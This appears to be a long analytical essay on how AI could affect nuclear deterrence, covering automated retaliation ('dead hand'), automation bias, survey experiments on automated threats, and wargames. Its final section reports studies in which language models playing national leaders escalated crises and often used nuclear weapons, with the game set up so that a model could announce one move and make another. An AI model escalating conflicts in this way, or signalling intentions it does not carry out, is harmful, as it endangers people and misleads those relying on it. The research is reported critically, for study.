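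The analogy with automated trading holds only if both sides let their machines attack without human approval. Trading firms let their programs act without approval because the programs can't make money otherwise. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he feared militaries would feel a similar pressure to keep up. Horowitz thinks they have strong reasons to resist it, since armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to control escalation themselves. Those reasons are strongest for nuclear weapons and weakest for defences against missiles, drones and cyberattacks, where a person may be too slow to help.

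Carefully testing each side's system on its own wouldn't remove the danger because, as in the price war, the danger comes from how the systems interact. No military will give a rival its best software for a joint test. AI Frontiers expects opposing military AIs to meet for the first time in a real confrontation.

A flash war could cause a nuclear crisis even if it involved no nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association warns that autonomous weapons could hit sites connected with an enemy's nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. Even without such a strike, leaders who found their forces in a battle they hadn't ordered would probably raise their estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack. Whether they then fired first would depend on their critical risk.

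### Which states will take the risk?

Horowitz tries to reconcile the two sides of the debate by predicting that the more confidence a nuclear-armed state has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways. A confident state has little to gain from a faster but less reliable system. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may accept a greater risk of accidents to make sure it can retaliate.

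Horowitz notes that American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core parts of their nuclear forces. In 2016, a senior Air Force general said he wanted a crew aboard the B-21 bomber, then in development, particularly for nuclear missions. Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as Poseidon, an underwater drone meant to travel long distances on its own. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than countries with safer arsenals do.

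The pattern fits, but it has at least one other explanation. Horowitz also suggests that autocrats may turn to machines because they distrust their soldiers, who might disobey an order to launch. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so their behaviour can't show whether distrust or vulnerability matters more. An autocracy with a very secure arsenal, or a democracy with a vulnerable one, would be a better test.

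The prediction also depends on which uses of AI are dangerous. An uncrewed submarine could stay at sea for months and would be hard to find, so it might make a small nuclear power more confident that it could retaliate. That would raise its rival's critical risk. But nobody would be on board to use their judgement if something went wrong. The same weapon could therefore make a deliberate first strike less likely and an accident more likely.

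If Horowitz is right, a state that loses confidence in its hidden missiles as surveillance improves has more reason to speed up its response by adopting launch on warning or some automation. Its rival then has more reason to fear an accidental attack and may make its own warning system more sensitive. Better surveillance could start this process even if it never became good enough for a disarming strike.

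Horowitz adds that the danger will change as people gain experience with AI. He describes three stages:

1. In the automation bias period, people expect too much of a new technology and trust it more than they should.
2. In the trust gap period, often after accidents or disappointments, they trust it less than it deserves.
3. In the calibrated period, their expectations roughly match what it can do.

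The first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. Leaders might rely on an early-warning algorithm that doesn't work well enough, or take chances in a crisis because they overestimate their surveillance. In the second stage, they might ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz's example of this trust gap is the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better weapons already available. In the nuclear case, he thinks a little distrust of a good algorithm could be a useful safeguard.

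Horowitz doesn't claim that every technology goes through these stages. The reputation of DVD players, for instance, rose steadily as they improved. Militaries may also never reach the third stage with AI. Calibration takes experience with a particular system, and under Hegseth's 30-day rule American forces would keep switching to newer models. People who have just learned the weaknesses of one model may have to start again with the next. Nuclear forces usually change much more slowly, so their operators have a better chance of learning what a system can't do.

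### What Russia means by deterrence

The critical risk depends on what each side thinks the other is about to do, so a misunderstood signal can be as dangerous as vulnerable missiles. Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that Russian and Western officials mean different things by "deterrence" and that AI may worsen their misunderstandings.

The Russian word for deterrence is *sderzhivanie*, which is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". In the Western sense, a deterrent threat is about what will happen if the rival acts. Russian strategists also use their term for steps taken beforehand to limit the rival's options, in peace as well as in war. Russia's official definition of strategic deterrence covers military and non-military measures. The 2024 version of its nuclear policy stresses keeping an enemy uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

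Suppose Russia moves missiles during a crisis to restrain NATO. Russian officials may see the move as a way to prevent war, while Western analysts may see it as preparation for an attack. If NATO leaders have a critical risk of 20%, and the move raises their estimate of the chance of a Russian attack from 15% to 25%, Russia's attempt at deterrence gives them a reason to strike.

People already make this mistake without AI. Zatsepina cites research on "mirror-imaging", in which Western analysts assume that Russians think about security the way Westerners do. She worries that developers will build such assumptions into software that gives quick answers without explaining them. Leaders under pressure might mistake a familiar prejudice for an objective finding. They would also have less time to ask a specialist on Russia for another opinion.

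Zatsepina bases her argument on Russian doctrine, speeches and earlier scholarship, and makes no claims about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. Her sources are good evidence that the two sides have different concepts, but not that AI widens the gap between them. She also cites scholars who think AI could help leaders understand an adversary's motives and red lines, though she expects this to fail when rivals deeply distrust each other. A system trained on Russian military writing might well interpret a Russian signal better than a hurried official who has never read any, though it would matter a great deal who built it and whether anyone had tested it against past crises.

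### What experts think

Horowitz admits that nobody can yet make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one", about how AI will affect nuclear stability. Militaries have only begun to use modern AI in nuclear systems, and much of that work is secret. The arguments about speed and surveillance are therefore mostly deductions from assumptions about technology and behaviour.

Researchers have asked experts because direct evidence is lacking. For *Emerging technology and nuclear security* (2021), Onderco and Zutt surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers. They concluded that new technologies destabilise nuclear deterrence by increasing nuclear risk, though they also saw new opportunities. The study covered emerging technologies in general, so its conclusion isn't specific to AI.

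The survey results are also old for this field. Onderco and Zutt presented them in October 2020 (VCDNP, *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*, 2020), more than two years before modern chatbots became widely known. Jaeck, whose research builds on the survey, notes that the experts came mainly from the West. This is a serious gap if Zatsepina is right about Russian thinking.

A newer study by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) drew on interviews with 32 experts. It grew out of a concern that keeping a person in charge of nuclear decisions may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI and other technologies can make that person's information less reliable. The danger is plausible, but the study did not measure how likely it is.

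The experts' agreement would be stronger evidence if they had seen many crises involving AI, but none has seen a nuclear one. Many have also read the same books and articles, so their 85 answers may amount to far fewer than 85 independent judgements. The survey is a useful record of what specialists feared in about 2020, but it can't settle the dispute between Bracken and Horowitz over whether AI can find a submarine.

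### Could superintelligence defeat retaliation?

Most of the doubts about surveillance concern existing technology, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that a superintelligent system could use better sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. If so, the first country with such a system could soon be the only nuclear power. Fear of this is one of the main reasons Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to sabotage each other's AI projects.

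Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think Aschenbrenner could be right but are not convinced. Nuclear weapons rely on fairly primitive technology and aren't connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly. Their locations are among a country's most closely guarded secrets. Better sensors can't recover the sound of a submarine's engine if the sea has drowned it out. Goldstein and Salib think an attack on the systems that transmit launch orders is more promising than one on the weapons themselves.

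James Fearon is more confident that retaliation will remain possible. In a chapter of the collection from Perry World House and RAND, he objects that some writers allow an imagined AI to do anything the laws of physics permit, which makes sensible policy discussion impossible. He suggests asking what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. It couldn't predict a decision that a general made by tossing a coin in private. It also couldn't test a first strike on a whole nuclear arsenal beforehand, although thousands of sensors, missiles and other parts would all have to work the first time.

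The defender could respond in many ways, such as adding decoys, isolating its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks or keeping more bombers in the air. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could move its missile submarines to Lake Superior and Russia could move its own to Lake Baikal. Even a perfect missile defence might not stop a country from smuggling small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. Fearon admits having no answer if an AI could control the minds of a country's leaders, but suspects that there would then be bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

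Fearon's argument about testing is strong against a planned first strike, because a leader would have to stake the country's cities on an AI system's estimate that thousands of untested steps would succeed. The argument is weaker against reciprocal fear, because the intended victim can't test the attack either and so can't be sure it would fail. Fearon thinks a panicked strike in a severe crisis is more likely than a planned one. Other contributors to the collection, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, worry that a state might attack simply because it believed its rival was close to being able to disarm it.

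Some defences that could preserve a state's ability to retaliate against a superintelligent attacker would also make it easier for an accident or a rogue officer to start a nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib expect that a frightened state might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone regularly tells it not to. Fearon mentions missiles that need no contact after launch, and nuclear devices hidden in an enemy's territory or on the seabed.

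Fearon advises states to make their second-strike forces more robust rather than race to build superintelligence or attack a rival's project. That advice doesn't depend on knowing how good AI will become, but some improvements to these forces take years and may not be ready in time. Until they are, a state's critical risk will depend partly on what its leaders believe about a rival's AI that they have never seen in use.

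## Does keeping humans in control weaken or strengthen deterrence?

A state that fears a first strike could let a machine order the retaliation. An attacker could no longer hope to avoid retaliation by killing the state's leaders or scaring them into not responding. But if the machine mistook a false alarm for an attack, nobody could stop it from launching a strike.

Schelling's work on commitment explains why a state might want to take humans out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car will win, provided the other driver can still swerve. Leaders in a nuclear crisis have had weaker ways to commit themselves, such as making public threats, putting missiles on high alert or letting junior officers launch them. These are weaker because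 someone must still choose to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that an automated launch system can make a threat more believable, because a computer will carry it out even if doing so is suicidal.

Automation raises q, the chance that a rival who acts will suffer the threatened response, and r, the chance that the rival will suffer it even after holding back. Suppose a rival would gain 10 by seizing an island and lose 200 if the other side retaliated, and it sees only a 3% chance that a human leader would retaliate. Its expected loss of 6 is too low to deter it. If a machine raised q to 95% and r to 2%, seizing the island would add (0.95 − 0.02) × 200 = 186 to the rival's expected losses, so it would hold back. But each crisis would now carry a 2% chance of an accidental launch, and the chance of at least one over ten crises would be 18%.

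If the rival had put the chance of human retaliation at 10%, the expected loss of 20 would have deterred it anyway, and the machine would only have added the risk of accidents. Automation therefore helps most when a state's threats are hard to believe, for instance because it is threatening nuclear war over another country's territory, and least when the state only wants to deter a nuclear attack on its own cities.

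### Perimeter and Petrov

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, is the closest any country is known to have come to automating retaliation. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership, and if it found none, it passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker.

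Scholars disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that, in most accounts, the system would have fired communication rockets to transmit the launch order. An official who receives the authority to launch can decide not to use it, but once a rocket broadcasts the order, the decision has in effect been made. The United States automated less of the process. A person had to activate its emergency message system, which then automatically delivered the launch order to commanders in the field.

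Perimeter is weak evidence that automation deters. Horowitz's account of it relies partly on 1990 and 1993 interviews with Soviet officials. If American leaders didn't know about the system during the Cold War, it can't have deterred them, just as the hidden Soviet warheads in Cuba didn't. It could still have made war less likely by reassuring Soviet leaders. Leaders who are sure that their country will retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch at the first warning.

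The best-known argument for keeping a person involved comes from 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. According to War on the Rocks, he doubted the warning because the system showed suspiciously few missiles and early-warning radars hadn't picked them up.

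Had Petrov reported an attack, his superiors might have ordered immediate retaliation, or they might have had the same doubts. Either way, he caught an error that a fully automated system would have acted on. One officer's good judgement doesn't show how often others would do as well, and some other cases are less flattering to people:

- In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selective data that mostly confirmed their belief in American aggression. The results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.
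- In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the answer.
- In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people. The automated identification system failed, and the crews were used to relying on its settings.

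A person overseeing an AI system can correct its mistakes, let them through or add new ones. How much human control adds to safety depends on how often each happens.

### Does America need a dead hand?

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They mainly feared that warning times were becoming so short that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles or nuclear-armed underwater drones could destroy the American command system before a president could give an order. An enemy that expected this might be tempted to strike first, and an automatic response would remove the temptation.

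Critics reply that AI warning systems are trained on simulated data and exposed to hackers, and that these weaknesses would matter even more if the system could also fire. An attacker could try to disable the system before striking, and a third country or a terrorist group could try to trigger it to start a war between its enemies. Disconnecting the system from the internet would not fully protect it, since Stuxnet reached Iran's centrifuges despite that precaution. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces, think accountable people must make the moral judgement to use nuclear weapons.

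The proposal's biggest weakness is that there are less dangerous ways to solve the same problem. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances. An officer with that authority might fire without good reason, but an officer can also doubt a warning, as Petrov did. Missile submarines give the surviving commanders time to find out what has happened.

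An attacker can be deterred without being certain of retaliation, because even a small chance of losing its cities can outweigh what it would gain. If it thought it had a 90% chance of silencing every American commander, it would still face a 10% risk of retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin's argument has more force in a severe crisis, when the attacker fears being struck first and so has more to gain by attacking. But the attacker would then also have to worry that the American machine might launch by mistake, which is another reason to strike first.

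### A blockade that fires by itself

An automated threat could also be much smaller than all-out retaliation. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, an article by Ved Shinde, retells a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz about the US naval blockade of Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. Suppose the American ships had been autonomous and programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the blockade line. If Moscow had known this beforehand, it alone would have decided whether to start a fight.

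In reality, a Soviet captain could hope that an American one would hesitate to fire the first shot of a possible nuclear war. The machines would have removed that hope, but only if the Soviet Union believed they were in charge. Horowitz sees convincing Moscow as the main difficulty, because it could have suspected a bluff. A rival can't see whether an admiral has kept a way to override the software, as it could see a driver throw away a steering wheel. The United States would also have had a good reason to lie, since it could get the deterrent benefit by announcing that it had given up control and avoid the danger by secretly keeping an override.

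Partial belief may be enough to deter, though. If Soviet leaders had seen a 30% chance that the machines were really in charge, and a 10% chance that a human crew would fire, they would have put the chance of being fired on at 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%, nearly four times the risk from an ordinary blockade. The announcement that machines were in charge would have had to be somewhat plausible, and refusing to let anyone examine the software might have made it less so. But letting the Soviet navy examine it could have shown the Soviets how to slip past.

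Both sides can also use this tactic. If the Soviet Union had sent autonomous ships programmed not to stop, two machines would have been heading for a collision that neither government wanted. An automated blockade would also have been worse than an ordinary one at everything except frightening the other side. Kennedy's ships could let a harmless vessel through, or wait while diplomats talked. A machine could do so only if its programmers had foreseen the situation, and the more exceptions they allowed, the weaker the commitment would have been.

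### The Estonia experiments

No state has openly used an automated nuclear threat against another, so Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz asked British people to imagine one. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. They tested three versions of the warning:

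1. An ambiguous threat, in which Putin adds only that Russia's radars and satellites could detect such an attack.
2. An explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries, with Putin making the final decision.
3. The same explicit threat, except that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect the NATO attack.

In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, which measures the threat's credibility. They also said whether Britain should join in using missiles or strike aircraft despite the warning, which measures the threat's effectiveness.

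The first study, in September 2023, had 800 members of the British public. All of them read the ambiguous threat, and then about half read an explicit threat in which Putin would decide, while the others read one involving an AI system. After the ambiguous threat, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, and 54% supported crossing it. After an explicit threat, 56% thought Russia would probably use one, and 45% supported crossing the line. Those who read about the AI system put the chance of a nuclear attack 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of the Putin group.

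The automated version stressed that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated these effects. In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the study with about 1,060 people and left that sentence out. The automated threat was again more credible. It also seemed slightly more effective, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The third study, in October 2024, used the milder wording on 117 members of the British parliament, all of whom read all three versions.

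| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs found the automated threat no more credible than the one Putin controlled, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. So the first study found that automation increased both credibility and effectiveness, the second found a clear effect only on credibility, and the third only on effectiveness. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later article for a general audience, reports that automated threats were more credible and made respondents readier to back down. That describes the first study well but leaves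 out the mixed results of the other two.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved and wanted to avoid the worst case, or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. The studies tested neither explanation. The result also depends on few people, since 9% of 117 is about ten MPs.

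Respondents' beliefs about accidents make the results more puzzling. In the first study, automation raised r, the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line, by more than 13 points, about as much as it raised q. If (q − r)C is what a target gains by holding back, the automated threat gave the public no more reason to hold back than the ordinary one. Among the MPs, the gap between average q and average r was 12.2 points when Putin decided and 10.9 when the decision was automated.

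Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident may itself encourage a target to give in. This makes sense if giving in would lead Russia to switch the system off, but nothing in the scenario guarantees that it would. Respondents may have assumed so, or fear may have made them more cautious without much calculation. Real leaders might react the same way, though Putin would gain less from automation if they asked what retreating would achieve.

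The studies also looked for a backlash against the state making the threat. Compared with the ambiguous threat, explicit ones made the public see Russia as more threatening, become more willing to increase defence spending significantly, and favour nuclear disarmament less. Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted that automation would make this backlash worse, but it didn't. They think the explicit threat may already have alarmed people so much that automation could add little. If so, when a leader has decided to make a nuclear threat, automating it would do little further damage to foreign opinion.

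### What an imaginary war can show

The two public studies randomly assigned people to read different versions, so any systematic difference between the groups must come from the wording. Historians of real crises can almost never isolate a threat's effect this way. The MPs' study compares each person's answers to different versions, shown in random order. This gives more precise results from a small group but makes it easier for respondents to guess what the researchers are testing. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research finding that this rarely distorts the results.

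The absolute figures are much less informative. Nobody knows whether the MPs who put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at 39% would say the same during a real invasion, with intelligence briefings, calls from allies and their families in London. Few of them would help make the decision. The survey also records a single answer, while a government facing such a threat could negotiate, stall, look for ways to blind the Russian sensors or announce an automated threat of its own.

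Most importantly, the experiments assume away the problem Horowitz raised about the blockade. Respondents learn from their intelligence services that the machine is on, so the results show only what an automated threat might achieve once the target believes in it. A version in which the agencies disagreed, or thought Putin was probably bluffing, would be a better guide to a real crisis. It would also be useful to test a defensive threat. Putin's threat in the scenario protects a conquest, so the results provide little evidence about whether a dead hand would help prevent a nuclear attack on its owner.

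### Would a person catch the mistake?

Human control protects against accidents only if people are willing to overrule the machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

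People who knew a little about AI were the most easily swayed by it. The estimated chance of switching after hearing from the AI was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Switching wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right, but the pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an operator rely on it more.

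In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the public. Those percentages are of all such rounds, including those in which the AI was right. Looking only at wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

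The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, whether it was an AI or a person. The public barely distinguished between the two levels of testing.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on trained officers, but it doesn't prove that training made the difference. Members of the public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and most weren't American. They were also right only 52% of the time in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, compared with 77% for the cadets. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

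Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that distrust of AI was more common than too much trust. The 45% figure is doubtful. The researchers say they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but they report 1,592 rounds, close to the 1,560 expected if they had included all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9). If they did include them all, they may have counted people who were right from the start, and whom the AI agreed with, as rejecting good advice.

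An officer watching for missiles is in a different position from a cadet identifying aircraft. Real alarms are so rare that the officer gets no practice at telling them from false ones, and a mistake in either direction could be catastrophic. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine hasn't warned them. But it does show that the protection provided by "a human in the loop" can vary widely. If one in twelve false alarms got past a trained officer and one in five got past an untrained one, a country with untrained officers would have more than twice as many disasters as a country with trained officers under the same formal rule.

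### Promises to keep people in charge

In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" at every step that matters for informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This seems to include early warning, since it informs the president's decision. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

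Biden left office two months later, but Horowitz still cited the agreement in 2026 as a sign that the two countries share an interest in avoiding accidental war. He listed China, France, Britain and the United States as states that had ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions, but not Russia, the country in his Estonia scenario. Schwartz and Horowitz noted in August 2026 that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired.

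None of these promises comes with inspections. The Arms Control Association calls human control of launch decisions necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone accountable. Horowitz would like a wider agreement to keep people in charge of launches. States unsure of their ability to retaliate are the most likely to want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically, and Horowitz expects that these states may refuse to sign.

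Such a promise is as hard to prove as the autonomous blockade. Neither Washington nor Moscow could easily convince the other that a machine was in charge, or that one wasn't. A state that wanted the benefits of both the promise and an autonomous system could sign the agreement and let rumours of a secret system circulate. The promises still give officials grounds to object to a dangerous project within their own government.

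The main American-led effort on conventional weapons is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines that about 60 countries have endorsed. It calls for training to reduce automation bias. The version Washington first promoted also recommended human involvement in all nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*. A draft text from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 asked states to detect and correct automation bias as far as possible.

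These documents require less than strict human control. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz explains that American policy and the laws of war essentially require human responsibility for any use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone. A commander can be responsible for deploying a weapon without choosing each of its targets. On that reading, the autonomous blockade could be lawful, and an admiral would be responsible for a mistaken sinking even though no person had decided to fire.

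### Does deterrence need imagination?

Shinde argues that deterrence depends on a human ability to imagine what comes next. He says people can see a conflict from an opponent's side and choose not to escalate, and that machines lack this ability.

He is right about the side receiving the threat. A threat deters people only if they can picture the consequences and care about them, as the respondents in the Estonia studies did. Imagination helps less on the side making the threat, because a leader who can vividly imagine a nuclear war is less likely to start one, and an opponent who knows this has less reason to believe the threat. This is why a machine without imagination looks useful for making threats.

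Imagination helps a leader end a crisis. A threat must come with a believable promise to spare a rival that complies, and someone has to recognise compliance when it takes an unexpected form, such as a ship that slows down without turning back. But the contrast between people and machines is less sharp in the historical cases than Shinde suggests. Petrov reportedly doubted the alarm because of the number of missiles and because radar had not detected them, and a well-designed program could also have checked both. In the same year, Soviet analysts who tried to reason as the Americans would imagined a first strike that nobody was planning.

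## What have wargames with people and language models shown?

Some of the crises that deterrence theory describes have happened only a few times, and others have never happened, such as two nuclear powers coming close to war with AI advising both. Researchers can study such a crisis in a wargame, with people or AI models playing the leaders. They can then run it again with one condition changed, which historians can't do with the Cuban missile crisis. Players may also argue with teammates for hours, so their choices are probably closer to a government's than the answers individuals give in survey experiments on automated threats.

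Proud Prophet, an American wargame played in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear war that ruined the world. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) reports that the game shocked the participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that governments could control nuclear escalation. But a single game isn't good evidence of how often players would escalate that far, because others might have stopped earlier.

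### Games with human players

RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) describes a game set in a future where China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and everyone has AI and autonomous systems. According to RAND's report on the game, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, a milder version of throwing away the steering wheel in Schelling's game of chicken. Crewed systems seemed better for deterrence than uncrewed ones, perhaps because attacking a crewed system would kill people.

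This is some of the only evidence for a "flash war", but it comes from one exploratory game. There was no matching game with slower machines, so it is hard to say how much of the escalation was due to speed.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, had comparison groups. They ran the same simulated crisis with 580 players in 115 teams. Some teams played online, and others played in Norway, Thailand, Argentina and at American institutions such as the Naval War College and Stanford. About 16% of the players called themselves nuclear experts.

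Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In one scenario, an equally strong neighbour had incited an uprising in a disputed region. In a second, harsher scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

Schneider and colleagues randomly varied whether a team had a cyberattack likely to disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, and whether the neighbour had one that could disable the team's.

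| Cyberattack available to | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The team only | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| The neighbour only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side | 28% | 0% |

If the four groups were roughly equal in size, about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the cyberattack. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about three times in 1,000.

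Schelling's account of surprise attack suggests that a team afraid of losing control of its weapons should be tempted to use them first. Teams that were vulnerable but could not disable another team's command system never did, and in the harsher scenario 48% of their players said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would still work. A team that could disable its neighbour's command system had less to fear from retaliation, which lowers its critical risk. The results therefore fit the theory's account of the temptation to strike first better than its account of the fear of being struck.

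Players were also very confident in cyberattacks. In the harsher scenario, 82% of teams used the cyberattack when only their side had it, and 92% did when both sides had it. Just over 30% of teams without it still included it in their plans. Of the 43 teams that planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, 20 planned to rely on a cyberattack alone, 19 to combine it with other kinds of attack, and 4 to use only other kinds.

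To make sure they could retaliate despite their vulnerability, many teams took the less visible risk of letting junior commanders or a machine launch nuclear weapons. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". This supports Horowitz's prediction that states unsure of their ability to retaliate will be tempted to automate.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyberattack more powerful than a real one would probably be, so the game represents a worst case. It also had no opposing team to respond to each cabinet's plan, so it could not test Schelling's fear that two sides could alarm each other into war.

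A government may know that its rival uses AI but not know how the rival uses it. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes games held in early 2023 with 29 people who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led a nuclear-armed state whose ally was under attack from another nuclear power, and the organisers had scripted the attacker to escalate in every round. One group knew how much AI the attacker had, and the other did not.

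The two groups chose similar mixes of diplomacy, economic pressure and force, and saw similar risks of nuclear war. But when the attacker struck the players' own country with conventional weapons, the group that knew less about its AI hit back harder. Players in that group argued for "escalating to de-escalate".

The similarities are weaker evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory than CSIS suggested, because neither group faced a rival without AI, and 29 players are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The harsher response is more informative, as it suggests that keeping military AI secret, which protects it from countermeasures, could also make a rival more aggressive once fighting has begun.

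Exercises on more advanced AI have had a different purpose. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council, discussed options their staffs had prepared, and advised the president on how to respond. This can expose gaps in American planning, but it can't show whether a rival would have held back, because every player was on the American side. MIRI's exercises came closer to testing MAIM because they had players on both sides.

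### Models as leaders

Researchers have also given the leaders' roles to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated conflicts between invented countries, often suddenly and in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

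Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models led two invented states loosely based on the superpowers of about 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads to its rival's 347, but only 16 army divisions to its rival's 140. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear move had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and the rival couldn't tell that this was an accident. Whichever side escalated further gained territory,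 and a lead of five points won the game.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

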